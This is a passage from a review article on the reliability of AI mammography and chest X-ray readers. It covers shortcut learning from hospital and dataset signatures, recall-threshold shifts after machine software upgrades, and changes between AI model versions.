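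Research on gist, radiologists' impression after a half-second glimpse that a mammogram is abnormal, offers some support for unseen signs. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* reports that experts did better than chance on earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer, though those images showed no visible sign of it. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* cites reports of the same signal in the healthy breast opposite a cancer. If those reports are right, tissue outside a radiologist's boxes can carry information about cancer.

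Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tried to find where in the image this signal is. They showed 34 radiologists normal mammograms, mammograms with cancer, and normal-looking mammograms from women who developed cancer within three years. Some versions had the coarse patterns filtered out, the reverse of the New York blur. On the normal-looking images from future patients, the mildest filter raised the AUC by 0.13, a large gain given that earlier studies of such images had found AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60. Oddly, of four increasingly strong filters, the first and third helped with these images, while the second and fourth lowered performance overall. Only 13 to 21 radiologists saw each filter, so some of this pattern may be due to chance.

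"Fine detail" is also much coarser in Raat and Evans's work than in the New York study. Their mammograms appeared about 10 cm tall on the screen. If the originals were 24 cm tall, the signal they describe lies mainly in patterns about 1 to 5 cm long in the originals. Even the strongest New York blur would have left such patterns almost intact. The gist studies make unseen signs more plausible in general, but they don't show that the New York networks had found any.

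The best evidence that software can find cancer where radiologists see nothing comes from a Norwegian review of missed cancers, described in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025). An AI system had correctly located 93 cancers that were missed at screening and diagnosed later. In 24 of these cases, four specialist radiologists found no sign of cancer on the old mammogram even in retrospect. Clues about the hospital or the machine could not have revealed where in the breast the cancers were. Some of the AI's marks may have been lucky, but luck is unlikely to explain all 24.

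Real signs that radiologists can't see probably exist, but there is little reason to think they explain the New York result. The details those networks used seemed to be scattered across the image and added little once a network had learned to do without them. Even if the details were real signs, the networks relied on them too heavily, because blurring made the networks less accurate on soft tissue lesions that radiologists still read as well as before.

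### Where newer systems look

Recent studies have compared human and machine reading by checking which areas commercial systems mark. Taib and colleagues tested a product from the Korean company Lunit, which funded the work, against 1,258 British mammogram readers on images of 1,200 breasts. The readers' average AUC fell from 0.878 to 0.851 when they had to point to the cancer as well as recall the right breast. The software's AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.929, and the software failed to locate 13 of 328 cancers.

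In a few cases, the software flagged a breast with cancer because of a spot elsewhere in it. It gave one 17 mm cancer a score of 7, below the recall threshold of 10, but gave 15 to a spot behind the nipple where few or no human readers had seen anything. The breast would still count as a correct recall. Such cases were rare, so this product mostly responds to the cancer itself. But a mark shows only where the software found something suspicious, not which details produced the score.

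*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined Norwegian mammograms that both the Lunit product and a research model had placed in their top 5% for suspicion. Among 120 women whose results were false alarms, and who remained free of cancer for up to six years, the marked feature was calcifications alone about 70% of the time, compared with 25% among 120 women with cancer. The most common feature in the women with cancer was a spiky mass, which never appeared in the cancer-free group.

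Two radiologists found a feature they could name at the marked spot in all but one of the 120 false alarms. They rated 93% of the cases as negative when they had earlier mammograms to compare, and 58% without them. The software's typical mistake here was to overrate specks that radiologists can see and dismiss. This is some evidence that invisible, spurious details are not the main cause of false alarms. But the evidence is limited because the study included only cases on which two different models agreed, which would exclude most false alarms caused by a quirk of one model.

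*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that the Lunit software tended to miss smaller cancers than human readers did, among 26 cancers on which they had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the 15 cancers that the software missed and 21 mm for the 11 that readers missed. One might expect the reverse if AI had a special advantage with fine detail. The sample is tiny, though, and a cancer counted as missed by readers if just one of several did not flag it.

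*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) instead looks inside the network, matching its individual units to named concepts. A network trained on mammograms had more units that matched mammographic concepts than one trained on other images. The method could reveal a unit that responds to something irrelevant, but it can't identify a sign that nobody has named yet.

### Evidence that would settle it

Testing across hospitals would distinguish between the two explanations better than more blurring would. Researchers could train one network on sharp mammograms and another on blurred ones, then compare them at hospitals and on machines new to both, testing each network at the level of sharpness it was trained on. If the fine details are real signs of cancer, the network trained on sharp images should keep an advantage nearly everywhere. If they are spurious, its advantage should shrink or reverse.

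Researchers can also compare a woman's two breasts, which are normally imaged at the same hospital with the same machine and software. If the network still gives the breast with cancer a higher score after the visible lesion is hidden, a clue about the hospital or machine could not explain the difference, although swelling or a marker near the lesion might. This test would miss any sign present in both breasts, as the gist signal may be. To detect such a sign, researchers would have to score normal mammograms from many hospitals and then follow the women at each one to see who develops cancer.

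## Models that learn the hospital instead of the disease

By 2018, researchers had a clear case of a medical network that used clues about the hospital. In 2017, CheXNet's developers had reported that their network could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had trained and tested it only on images from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network and tested it on images from elsewhere.

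The 158,323 X-rays came from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were taken with portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive case.

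The table gives the AUC of each network on new images.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the group tested the same images separately by hospital. Pooling lets a model raise its score by telling the hospitals apart, even though the X-rays are no easier to read.

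### A high AUC without any sign of disease

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of A's patients and 2% of B's have the disease. A model that detects only which hospital took the image gives every image from A a score of 0.30 and every image from B 0.02. The AUC compares each of the 320 diseased images with each of the 1,680 healthy ones.

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Pairs | Result |
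|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 294,000 | Correct |
| A | A | 210,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 19,600 | Tie |
| B | A | 14,000 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so the AUC is (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or 0.76. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The model would be useless to a doctor at A or B because it only identifies the hospital, which the doctor already knows. The combined AUC also depends on how many X-rays each hospital supplied. If B had supplied 3,000 instead of 1,000, the same model's AUC would be 0.82.

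After outside reviewers had seen their work, Zech and colleagues sorted their pooled images by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

Based on their figures, in roughly three-quarters of the pooled pairs the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from the NIH. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and did as well as the jointly trained network within each hospital, would have a pooled AUC of about 0.93, almost the same as the network's 0.931. This doesn't prove that the network ranked images this way, but it shows that the higher pooled AUC requires no more skill at reading lungs than the two lower within-hospital AUCs do.

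### Recognising the hospital and relying on it

A network trained to identify the source hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that the cause was subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

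A network could also tell, without error, whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked at the images.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model that can recognise an image's source does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. Pneumonia was somewhat more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%). But about 93% of the portable images came from the wards, so sorting by department would give an AUC of only about 0.51 and would help a network very little.

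Zech and colleagues tested whether networks relied on the hospital by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled images | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
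| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks appeared to perform better the more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, but they did no better in Indiana. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals in the last column overlap.

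### COVID-19 detectors

Two years later, many groups training networks to find COVID-19 on chest X-rays took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. This is the two-hospital example with prevalences of 100% and 0%, so a model that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a web collection, and many had been cropped from figures in scientific papers. Its negatives came from the NIH. The networks did very well on new images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks lost just as much. Counting only the Spanish patients whose X-rays a radiologist had thought showed COVID-19 did not help either, so the drop was probably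 not caused by a difference in what "positive" meant.

The group then edited the images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

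They also trained a CycleGAN, the method used in Zurich to forge cancers, to turn negative X-rays into positive ones. It altered the lungs but also redrew markers and changed the image borders. The networks could therefore have used real signs of disease as well as shortcuts.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department at the University of Washington, that doctors rarely if ever used them in clinical care, since COVID-19 was usually diagnosed with a laboratory test.

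### The same problem in mammography

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification*, tested three published networks and three of their own. The published networks' reported AUCs were 0.88 to 0.95 on a large public collection of scanned film mammograms, and the group's own networks reached 0.71 to 0.79. On three other collections, all six networks had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65.

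Shortcuts can't explain all of that failure. At least one of the new collections was digital, a large distribution shift from scanned film. According to HealthExec, the researchers blamed differences in patients and disease as well as imaging systems. Case selection also matters. *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography* reports that AUCs fell from 0.85 to 0.7 when the test used a whole film collection instead of the subset chosen for an earlier study.

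Some public collections nearly give away the answer. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, trained simple classifiers on information that should say nothing about cancer. In a Saudi collection, the width and height of the image file distinguished suspicious mammograms from normal ones with an AUC of 0.979. Resizing every image to the same dimensions removes that clue, but crude measures of sharpness and contrast still gave 0.847. (Contrast may partly reflect the breast itself, so that second figure is harder to interpret.)

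In part of a Chinese collection, the patient's serial number predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.9926, so cancers and benign cases must be in separate stretches of the list. A network given only pixels doesn't have the serial number, but any change of machine or settings between those stretches could become a shortcut. Other collections looked better, such as the Portuguese INbreast collection, where file dimensions predicted cancer no better than chance (AUC 0.486).

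Pretraining on mammograms doesn't remove such signatures. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a network already trained on mammograms and added a simple classifier on top. The classifier identified which of three collections an image came from with an AUC of 0.9998, even though the group had prepared all the images identically and removed the markers.

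The same group tried to improve detection of suspicious mammograms in Newfoundland's screening programme by adding cancers from the other two collections to the training data. The AUC on Newfoundland images fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. The researchers attribute the drop to the classifier learning to recognise images from the other collections, since every such image in the training data was positive.

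Their own results don't fit this explanation well. They also tested the classifiers on mixtures in which all the normal images came from Newfoundland and many of the positive ones came from abroad. A classifier that had learned to label foreign images as cancer should have had an AUC close to 1 on that test, but the AUCs were only about 0.65. Adding the outside cancers clearly hurt performance in this experiment, but a shortcut may not have been the reason.

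### Larger pretrained models

Chest drains are the standard example of a shortcut that comes from treatment. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube to let the air out, so a network can do well at detecting pneumothorax by finding the tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. It also cites a study of six models pretrained on images and text, all of which did better when a drain was present.

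In the researchers' own tests of one of the six, MedCLIP, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. Labelling errors may have hidden part of the gap by mixing images with and without drains. Software had labelled the drains in patients without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers looked at five of those images, three labelled as having no drain did have one.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a different test, in which a generator adds one disease to a real, normal X-ray and leaves the rest alone. All the models tested, including the two large pretrained ones, changed their scores for other diseases too. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. One of the pretrained models, Ark+, showed the smallest effects overall but raised its scores for every other finding when the generator added a lung mass. Some diseases occur together, so not every such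 change is a mistake, but it is hard to justify all of them.

These studies tested research models, mostly on public data. They show that model size and pretraining do not prevent shortcuts, but they don't measure how much any commercial AI reader depends on them.

### What radiologists do with the same clues

None of these studies reports having radiologists diagnose the same images, so the comparison has to rest on other evidence.

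Radiologists use information beyond the current image. In the Aberdeen and Norwegian studies, they dismissed many of the software's flags after comparing the images with earlier mammograms. Zech and colleagues note that doctors also diagnose pneumonia partly from the patient's history and symptoms, which the study's networks were not given.

Radiologists may also become more likely to report a disease where it is common than where it is rare, though none of the shortcut studies measured this. If so, they would resemble the networks in that a patient's result would depend partly on where she was examined. A high rate of pneumonia on a ward is legitimate evidence, but a doctor who knows the rate can count it twice if the software's score already includes it without any indication.

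People can also see and name many of the objects that mislead networks. Annotators without medical expertise marked the drains in 3,709 of the X-rays that Pedersen and colleagues used. A radiologist should know that a drain means someone has already treated the patient, and that its absence doesn't rule out a pneumothorax. It is reasonable to expect her to discount the drain, but the shortcut literature appears to contain no direct test of this. She also can't discount signs that people can't make out in the images, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes brain-scan models that used such signs of sex and race.

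### Remedies

Training on more hospitals has had mixed results as a remedy, and it helps little if the source of an image still predicts the diagnosis. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on two hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, but the margin could have been due to chance. In mammography, *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks* reports AUCs of 85% to 87% after training on 4,895 film and digital images, and 85% to 90% after training on 2,414 digital images alone.

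Balancing disease rates across hospitals deals with that directly. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. When Zech and colleagues equalised the pneumonia rates, the pooled AUC fell to 0.739, which was close to the 0.732 in Indiana and a more accurate measure of the model's performance. However, balancing only works for recorded factors, and even when two hospitals have equal disease rates, the rates can still differ between machines.

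Developers can also train a network to discard information about the source. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites a microscope-image example in which this lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Simpler corrections may remove less of this information. According to *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), adjusting the average and spread of brain-scan measurements at each site can leave the site predictable. If all the positive cases come from one source, as in some COVID-19 datasets, no method can separate the source from the disease.

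Testing a model separately on each hospital's images takes almost no extra work and should be routine. In the two-hospital example, this would reveal the model's reliance on the hospital, because within each test it couldn't use differences between hospitals to predict disease. Developers can also split results by machine. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports significantly lower sensitivity on one type of mammography machine and no significant differences among the others.

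### Why one new hospital is not enough

Testing at an outside hospital catches many weak models. In a Johns Hopkins review, about 81% of 86 imaging algorithms did worse on outside data (reported in Radiology Business, *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*).

But a single outside test can miss a problem. Each of the two networks trained on a single hospital did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at its own, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana. The Indiana test had 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop in performance. An outside hospital may also have easier cases, which could hide a real drop.

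A larger test would still miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, and that one difference in patient positioning also appeared in both. If such a feature is correlated with the disease in both places, the AUC at the new hospital will be high even if the model relies on that feature instead of signs of the disease. Editing the feature, as they did with the markers, is a better check because it changes the suspected shortcut without changing the patient's lungs.

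Chest drains are the hardest shortcut to detect because hospitals everywhere use them. A network that relies on drains to identify collapsed lungs could pass repeated tests at other hospitals and then, as Zech and colleagues warn, miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who hasn't been treated yet and so has no drain.

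## A software upgrade on mammography machines

An AI reader can pass a test at the hospital that will use it and still fail later, when the manufacturer updates the X-ray machines' software. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case. The Aberdeen group, which later ran the GEMINI study, tested a commercial AI reader called Mia on stored mammograms from three years of screening in one Scottish region. The women had already received their results, so Mia's errors harmed nobody.

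### Nearly half the women recalled

The 55,916 examinations took place between April 2016 and March 2019 on five Hologic machines of the same model. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and its supplier, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the recall threshold at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on this model. The researchers therefore gave the company 16,204 examinations, from which it calculated a threshold of 0.2938 for Aberdeen. At this threshold, the recall rate on four of the machines jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each machine. Metadata in the image files showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7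 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new one, a roughly threefold rise.

The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once, and Mia stayed the same throughout.

The first human reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. Human sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. There were only 66 screen-detected cancers after the upgrade, so a moderate fall in human sensitivity could have gone undetected. The specificity figure is much more certain because it is based on more than 10,000 women.

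The upgrade doesn't explain most of the 47.7%, however, because only 10,256 of the examinations came after an upgrade. Even if Mia flagged all of them at the supplier's threshold, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the 45,660 earlier ones. The larger problem was using that threshold on an unfamiliar model of machine, and the upgrade then made that problem worse.

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old one and 0.4319 for the new one. The table shows the results on the 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set thresholds.

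| | Mia, supplier's threshold | Mia, threshold for each version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia flagged 3,450 more women than the first reader. It also flagged 16 more screen-detected cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. It flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1%), including 15 of the 56 for which clinicians could see no lesion when they re-examined the screening images. Recalling 13% of women at random would have caught about seven of the 56.

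A recall rate of 13.0% is still too high to use Mia without human readers. The British standard is below 9% after double reading and arbitration. Mia's rate also ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across the five machines, even though they were all the same model.

Two of the paper's authors worked for Kheiron. University researchers calculated the results in a secure system that the company could not access, and the company ran Mia without seeing which women had cancer.

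### Why AUC can miss the failure

Mia's AUC on all 55,916 examinations was 0.95, but a high AUC doesn't show that a system is ready for use, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a woman with cancer scores s, a healthy woman scores t, and an upgrade adds a constant c to both, then s + c > t + c exactly when s > t, so their order doesn't change. The recall decision, however, compares each score with a fixed threshold T, and s + c > T is the same condition as s > T − c. Raising every score by c therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by c.

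Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve centred on 2.33. The AUC is then 0.95, and a threshold of 1.645 recalls 5% of the healthy women.

| Added to every score | AUC | Healthy women recalled, per 10,000 | Cancers flagged, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.95 | 124 | 53 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 500 | 75 |
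| +0.6 | 0.95 | 1,480 | 90 |
| +1.0 | 0.95 | 2,595 | 95 |

Adding 0.6 almost triples the false alarms, an increase about as large as the one in Aberdeen. It also raises sensitivity, so the AI reader would look as good as before or better in a report that gave only AUC and sensitivity.

A downward shift is more dangerous. Staff would see fewer false alarms, which they might welcome, while the AI reader would miss 22 more cancers in every 100. Where women are screened every three years, some of those cancers could take that long to be found.

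Pooling images from before and after an upgrade does little to make the shift visible in the AUC. If 18% of examinations come after a shift of 0.6, the same share as came after the upgrade in Aberdeen, the pooled AUC falls only from 0.950 to 0.946. Some healthy women scored after the shift outrank cancers scored before it, but cancers scored after the shift also outrank more of the earlier healthy women, and the two effects nearly cancel.

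A real upgrade probably won't add the same amount to every score, but any change that keeps the scores in order leaves the AUC unchanged. If an upgrade also scrambles the order, the AUC falls, and moving the threshold can't restore it.

A Spanish-led study, *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller shift of this kind in real data. It tested version 1.6 of Transpara, which scores examinations from 1 to 10, on 17,777 examinations at one institution. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on Hologic machines, and the researchers concluded that the system was robust. At a threshold of 10, though, Transpara flagged 13.6% of the women without cancer on Siemens machines and 10.3% on Hologic machines. Its sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens and 81.8% on Hologic, but the Hologic group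 had only 33 cancers, so that gap could easily be chance. The difference in false alarms is unlikely to be chance, although the two groups of women may have differed slightly.

### Thresholds from another manufacturer's images

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured the effect of setting an AI system's threshold on the wrong images. They ran three systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines, set each system's threshold on one manufacturer's images, applied it to the other's, and compared the results with those from the correct threshold.

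| | Philips threshold on GE images: cancers detected | False positives | GE threshold on Philips images: cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | −30% | −78% | +33% | +442% |
| System 2 | −13% | −39% | +11% | +63% |
| System 3 | −33% | −70% | +33% | +436% |

An increase of 442% means more than five times as many false positives. Two of the systems would have missed about three in ten of the cancers they should have detected on GE machines. The simulation assumed that the AI replaced the radiologists, so human arbitration could reduce either kind of error in practice.

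The second system varied much less than the other two, so sensitivity to the machine depends partly on the product. All three systems distinguished cancers from healthy cases better on Philips images than on GE images. Changing the threshold would not remove that difference. The manufacturer had the largest effect of the six kinds of mismatch the group tested, though mismatched age groups and breast densities also mattered.

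The main evidence on the other side comes from a test of Mia itself, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023). The test used 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary, with thresholds that the supplier had set beforehand on other women's data. Across three British centres, one using Hologic machines, one GE and one Siemens, Mia's sensitivity ranged only from 76.9% to 79.9% and its specificity from 89.2% to 89.9%. Both were higher in Hungary, where the machines came from a fourth manufacturer.

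The study also simulated double reading with Mia as the second reader, and found results no worse than ordinary double reading for every manufacturer. This simulation is a weak test of false alarms because, when Mia flagged a woman whom both original readers had passed, it used the original second reader's opinion and did not recall her. Even an AI reader that flagged half of all women would have added few recalls. The extra flags would have appeared as arbitrations, which did rise from 3.3% of examinations to 12.3%.

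Kheiron partly funded the study, and many of the authors were its employees or paid consultants. An outside research company did the statistical analysis, and public grants supported the British part. The commercial interest is a reason for caution, but the consistent results at the British centres are still evidence that an AI reader can work on machines from different manufacturers.

The Aberdeen paper cites an earlier version of this evaluation as the source of the 0.1117 threshold. The product had performed steadily on machines from four manufacturers, but in Aberdeen it recalled nearly half the women screened on a newer model from one of the four. Manufacturer is evidently too broad a category for predicting how the product will perform. Schurz and colleagues likewise found significant differences between two Swedish regions that both used GE machines, probably because they had different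 models and software versions.

### How varied the machines are

A British survey shows that software updates and local settings are routine. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 machines from 28 medical physics services between January 2023 and February 2024. They took the settings from images of a plastic test object that the services use for quality checks.

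| Model | Machines | Workstation software versions | Image processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

That makes 36 combinations of model and workstation software in a little over a year, not counting differences in processing. The seven Fujifilm machines belonged to five screening units, each with its own processing settings. One Siemens site used a setting that was named after the site and appeared nowhere else. The X-ray dose also varied. Of the 75 Siemens machines, 45 used more than the manufacturer's standard dose, including eight that used 50% more. A higher dose reduces noise, but the longer exposure gives the woman more time to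 move and blur the image.

The group also followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. One version stayed in use for ten years, while others were gone after a year or two. Hologic's release notes describe changes such as a higher dose for thinner breasts and a fainter white line at the skin. Suppliers' notes are sometimes incomplete, and clinics cannot always reverse an update that causes problems.

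The audit did not run any AI reader on the images, so it cannot show how many of these differences affect AI results, though many probably don't. Mackenzie and colleagues cite the Aberdeen study as evidence that some do. The Aberdeen paper reports a threefold rise in recalls after the software changed from version 1.7 to 1.8, but Mackenzie and colleagues describe the rise as "approximately four times" and link it to a different version.

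Setting a threshold for every version would take a lot of data. Kheiron used 200 confirmed cancers for its Aberdeen calibration, and screening there found about 150 a year, so collecting that many on a new version would take about 16 months. By then the manufacturer might have replaced that version. Aberdeen's three years of images included so few cancers from after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more. De Vries and colleagues suggest national collections of images, since many centres would have neither the cases nor the expertise to set thresholds themselves.

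Noticing a shift is much easier than correcting it. If an AI reader normally flags 10% of women and an upgrade triples that rate, the next 300 examinations will produce about 90 flags instead of 30. Staff can see this within weeks, without waiting for diagnoses. They could then move the threshold until the flag rate returns to 10%, but this would restore the old sensitivity only if the upgrade had not changed the order of the scores.

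Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong argument for storing the unprocessed images and training AI readers on those instead, partly because unprocessed images change less often. New processing software would then not affect an AI reader, but a new dose setting or detector still could.

### What the same settings do to radiologists

Mackenzie and colleagues cite several reader studies in which image processing also affected human decisions. In one, by Warren, Halling-Brown and colleagues (2017), it caused readers to miss some malignant soft tissue lesions. The radiologists in the New York blur experiment had little trouble with that type of lesion, so processing must be able to interfere with detection in ways that simple blur does not. Radiation dose also affects how well people find faint clusters of calcifications.

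*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* points out two effects that could plausibly explain this: sharpening or blurring can make the edges of tumours and harmless cysts look more alike, and processing can make harmless areas resemble small calcifications.

*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) makes the most direct comparison of radiologists and software. It covered 28,278 screening mammograms from one American health system, 324 of them from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The researchers tested 11 AI models from an international competition, the DREAM Challenge, along with an ensemble of models from the competition. They looked for associations between accuracy and seven parameters: machine version, X-ray tube voltage, exposure delivered, relative exposure, paddle size, compression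 force and breast thickness.

The performance of both the AI and the radiologists varied with the parameters, by up to 10% for sensitivity and 5% for specificity, but not always with the same parameters. The table shows the change in specificity when a parameter increases by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between examinations.

| | AI ensemble | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
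| More X-ray exposure | −4.5% | No significant change |
| More compression force | No significant change | −1.3% |

If the 4.5% means percentage points, it amounts to 450 more false alarms per 10,000 healthy women.

These associations come from routine data, so the settings may not have caused the errors. Thicker breasts need more exposure, for example, and Riveira-Martin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between thickness and dose on their Hologic machines. The American researchers adjusted for several clinical factors, but some of the apparent effect of exposure may still be due to differences between the breasts.

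The AI models were also weaker than current commercial products. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* tested the DREAM ensemble on women at a Los Angeles health system. At the same specificity as the radiologists, the ensemble had a sensitivity of 54.7%, compared with 82.6% for the radiologists. A better AI reader might respond less to exposure. But Mia, a commercial product, responded strongly to a change that had no visible effect on the human recall rate.

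Together, the studies suggest that radiologists and AI readers are both sensitive to how a machine makes and processes an image, but to different aspects of it. Checking only whether radiologists are satisfied with the new images could therefore miss a change that affects how the AI performs.

### When the AI itself changes

The AI reader also receives updates. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the AI reader Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. A score of 10 means high risk, and in the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7, examinations with that score went to a second reader.

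| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, screen-detected cancers | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| All examinations scoring 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 10, of 737 | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers scoring 10, of 200 | 90 | 89 |
| Radiologists' false alarms scoring 10, of 3,071 | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better overall and has a higher AUC, but it lowered the scores of some cancers while raising others. The number of interval cancers scoring 10 fell by only one because 23 rose to that score and 24 dropped below it. Among the screen-detected cancers, 58 rose and 11 dropped. In three of those 11, both radiologists had rated the image at least moderately suspicious. Under triage, all 11 would have lost their second reader after the update.

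The new version also gave its highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. If radiologists saw those scores while reading, they might find it harder to dismiss a harmless finding. The study could not test this, because the radiologists had read the images without the AI. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the differences between the versions could be larger or smaller on other machines.

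Human readers change too, but more gradually. Aberdeen had 11 readers, so when one left, the others carried on as before. A new AI version replaces the old one for every examination from the day the clinic installs it.

A clinic can check a new AI version before using it by running the old and new versions on past mammograms with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did. It can't test an upgrade to the X-ray machine this way, because it can't repeat past examinations on the upgraded machine. If the clinic had kept the unprocessed images, and the manufacturer let it run them through the new processing software, it could test that part of the upgrade before screening women with it.

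## Google's AI reader in NHS breast screening

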